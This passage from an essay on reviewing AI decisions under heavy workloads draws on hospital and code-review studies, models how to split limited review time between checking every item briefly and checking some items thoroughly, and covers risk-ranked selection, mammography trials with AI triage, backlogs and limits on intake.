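The speed-up didn't last. Transporters slowed down after about four hours of unusually heavy work. In the surgical unit, a week with load one percentage point above normal lengthened later stays by about 2%. Patients who arrived after such a period were also more likely to die in hospital. Kc and Terwiesch report a 2.2% increase in mortality for a 10% increase in overwork, but their formula shows that both figures are percentage points. The effect is large compared with the average death rate of 6.8%, but its margin of error is very wide, and sustained overwork of that size was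 uncommon. High load during the stay had no clear effect on deaths in hospital.

The researchers couldn't measure how speed affected the quality of the work in the transport job, because the hospital didn't record when someone took a patient to the wrong place. Most organisations that review AI decisions have the same gap in their records.

Speeding up also has a limit. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of 203 California hospitals, found that as hospitals filled up, they discharged patients early, but above 93% occupancy, stays became longer again. The patients who remained appeared to need more work. Reviewers who clear the easy items first would similarly be left with the hard ones.

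Code reviewers seem to respond to overload in similar ways. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), they may decline review requests or approve changes quickly to clear the queue. In GitHub data from Yu and colleagues, the approval rate for AI agents' code was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of each reviewer's reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the rise for agents' code tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Both findings make it less likely that approval rose simply because the agents' code had improved.

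Without instructions, then, an overloaded team is likely to end up checking everything briefly. On the illustrative curve, that is often the wrong choice.

### Fifteen seconds for everything or half a minute for some

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours (28,800 seconds) of effective review time for 1,920 items. An even split gives each item 15 seconds. Ten of those are dead time, so the reviewer catches only 14% of the errors.

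The reviewer could instead pick items at random, spend t seconds on each and leave the rest unreviewed. With T seconds in total and N items, the share of all errors caught is

$$S(t) = \frac{T}{N} \times \frac{P(t)}{t}$$

provided that there isn't enough time to give every item t seconds. T and N are fixed, so the best choice is the t that makes P(t)/t, the catch rate per second spent, as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

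$$e^{(t-d)/\tau} = 1 + \frac{t}{\tau}$$

With a dead time of 10 seconds and a time constant of 30, the best time per item is 31.6 seconds. Up to that point, each further second on an item adds more than the average second spent on it so far, because the reviewer has already spent the time needed to understand the case. After that, the reviewer does better by opening another item. The ceiling cancels out of the equation, so it doesn't affect the answer.

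| Time on each reviewed item | Share of items reviewed | Catch rate on those items | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 20 s | 75% | 26% | 19% |
| 31.6 s | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| 60 s | 25% | 73% | 18% |
| 120 s | 13% | 88% | 11% |

An organisation can benefit without knowing its curve precisely, since spending anywhere from 20 to 60 seconds on each reviewed item clearly beats splitting the time evenly across all items. Reviews can also be too long, since two minutes on an eighth of the items is worse than 15 seconds on all of them.

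By the same calculation, a reviewer who has at least 31.6 seconds per item on average should review everything and split the time evenly, because beyond that point each extra second on an item helps less than the one before. A reviewer with less time should skip some items.

Overhead makes it more attractive to skip some items, because reviewers don't have to load the files or fill in the forms for those items. At a quota of 100 items an hour, a reviewer who opens every item has 16 seconds for the evidence in each, after 20 seconds of overhead, and catches 16% of errors. Opening only 56% of the items and spending 64 seconds on each, including overhead, would catch 34%.

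Partial review is also easier to defend in a safety analysis. At 34.3 seconds per item, the reviewer covers 44% of the items and catches about 22% of all errors. Unlike the 15-second reviews, each of these reviews meets the minimum time for claiming a 50% catch rate. But about 78% of the errors still get through, so allocating review time better doesn't remove the need for enough reviewers.

### When a brief look at everything is better

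The case for skipping items depends on dead time, the time a reviewer spends on an item before they can start finding errors. If reviewers could find errors immediately, the first second on any item would be the most productive, and they should spread their time evenly. With the dead time set to zero and the rest of the curve unchanged, reviewers who spend 15 seconds on every item catch 35% of errors, while those who spend 31.6 seconds on a random 48% of items catch 28%. Reviewers can probably start finding errors almost immediately in photographs and short posts, but not in forty-page files.

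Checking every item briefly can also be better if some errors are both severe and easy to see, such as a payment with three extra zeros. Suppose reviewers start to notice such an error after two seconds, with a time constant of five seconds and a maximum detection rate of 95%. Spending fifteen seconds on every item then catches 88% of these errors, while the partial review catches 45% because nobody opens the other items. If 2 of the queue's 38 errors are of this kind, the brief review catches about 0.9 more of them and 2.9 fewer of the others. It is the better choice if one severe error does more harm than about three and a half ordinary ones.

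If the severe errors are hard to see, neither approach is good enough. On the original curve, a fifteen-second review misses 86% of them. If any unreviewed item could do severe harm, the organisation therefore has to hold items back until someone has time to review them properly. The law may also entitle each person to a human decision, and reviewing a random half would not meet that requirement.

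### Choosing which items to review

If the organisation has some idea of which items are likely to be wrong, checking those catches more errors than checking a random selection. Suppose a risk score puts 60% of the errors in the top fifth of the 1,920 items. In eight hours, the reviewer can spend 75 seconds on each of those 384 items and catch 80% of their errors, which is 48% of all errors. That is more than twice what the best random selection achieves in the same time.

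Reviewers should spend more time on the riskier items among those they open. Lijo draws on search theory by Koopman, who showed that the best search covers only places where the target is likely enough to be, and leaves the same chance in each of them that a target remains. On the illustrative curve, an item that is twice as likely to be wrong as another should get about 21 more seconds.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong, and a reviewer had time to check 20% of the total. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by risk left about 60%. No method could have done better, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

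They also tried a ranking that favoured errors a reviewer could easily correct from the available evidence. It covered the same number of wrong answers as the ranking by risk, but left 72% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88%. However, it sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review and none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, which Park and colleagues had rated as twice as harmful as a wrong number. The test involved no human reviewers and had far more errors than an ordinary queue, so it shows how a ranking distributes attention, not how many errors people would catch.

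An organisation that relies on a ranking therefore needs to review some low-ranked items at random to find out which errors the ranking misses. Exempting a category of items from review requires more evidence. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to establish that with 95% confidence.

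These samples need thorough reviews because hurried reviewers would underestimate the error rate, but thorough reviews leave time for fewer items. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a study of automated audits of computer-aided design programs, found that no single audit depth was always best. On a fixed budget, deeper audits could make the evaluation of AI models less reliable because they covered fewer tasks.

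Simple categories can also replace a risk score. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes matching the amount of oversight to the regulatory importance of the code. It rejects reviewing none of the AI-written code, and also rejects reviewing all of it, arguing that this uses up the time AI saves. Some developers already prioritize informally. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 40% reported sorting their review queue by importance or by where they could add the most value.

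### AI that decides how many people look

The best evidence on AI pre-screening comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. That alone would cut the number of readings by 45%, and the trial reported a 44% reduction in workload.

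*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which was not statistically significant. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those the readers missed, were 12% less common with AI support. That difference could be chance, but it is reassuring that the figure didn't rise.

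Larger studies without random assignment have had similar results. In the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

These trials don't show that people can safely skip the items an AI rates as low-risk, because in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram and the software removed only second readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from the marks. Even so, it is strong evidence that a risk score can help an organisation decide where extra attention is worthwhile.

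Using AI to pre-screen other kinds of AI decisions has a weaker basis. Developers could train the breast cancer software on mammograms whose outcomes doctors later confirmed. A language model that checks another model's benefit decisions may share that model's blind spots. Naito also objects that someone has to verify the AI checker if a person remains accountable for the result. That is true, but an organisation can do this on a sample, which takes much less time than reviewing every decision.

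### Holding items back and limiting intake

An organisation can also hold every decision until someone has reviewed it for the minimum time. At 34.3 seconds per item, the reviewer in the earlier example would finish about 840 of each day's 1,920 items and carry over 1,080. After five days, the backlog would be 5,400 items, more than six days of work, and still growing.

Naito proposes a cap of this kind on reviewers' total weekly hours. The cap protects the quality of review whatever the volume, but the backlog will keep growing if work arrives faster than reviewers complete it. He argues that the backlog is still preferable because managers and the public can see a queue but not a collapse in quality. That is convincing for decisions that can wait, but for someone who needs a benefit payment to cover this month's rent, a delay can do as much harm as a wrong refusal.

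The remaining option is to limit how much arrives. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each person to two submissions a month. Such limits can meet resistance. In 2007 the US patent office capped the number of claims in an application, but applicants challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it two years later.

People may also respond to a limit on the number of items by making each one bigger, so the workload rises while the number stays constant. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito therefore suggests combining the limit with a score based on countable features such as length and references. In his simulations, this combination postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but the advantage disappeared if applicants learned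 to evade the score within about six years. Even with both measures, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run. Naito chose the growth rates himself, so these results illustrate his assumptions more than they predict what will happen.

Unlike a patent office, an employer that runs its own AI system can make the system produce less. It can also require whoever uses the AI to check the output before asking for a review. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats reviewers' time as a shared resource that developers use up when they submit unchecked AI code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, 26% called low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a major problem. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 41% thought that requiring a change to be ready before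 anyone requests a human review could reduce the burden. Such a rule lowers L for the reviewer only if developers check their work, and a developer with an output target has the same reasons to rush as a reviewer with a quota.
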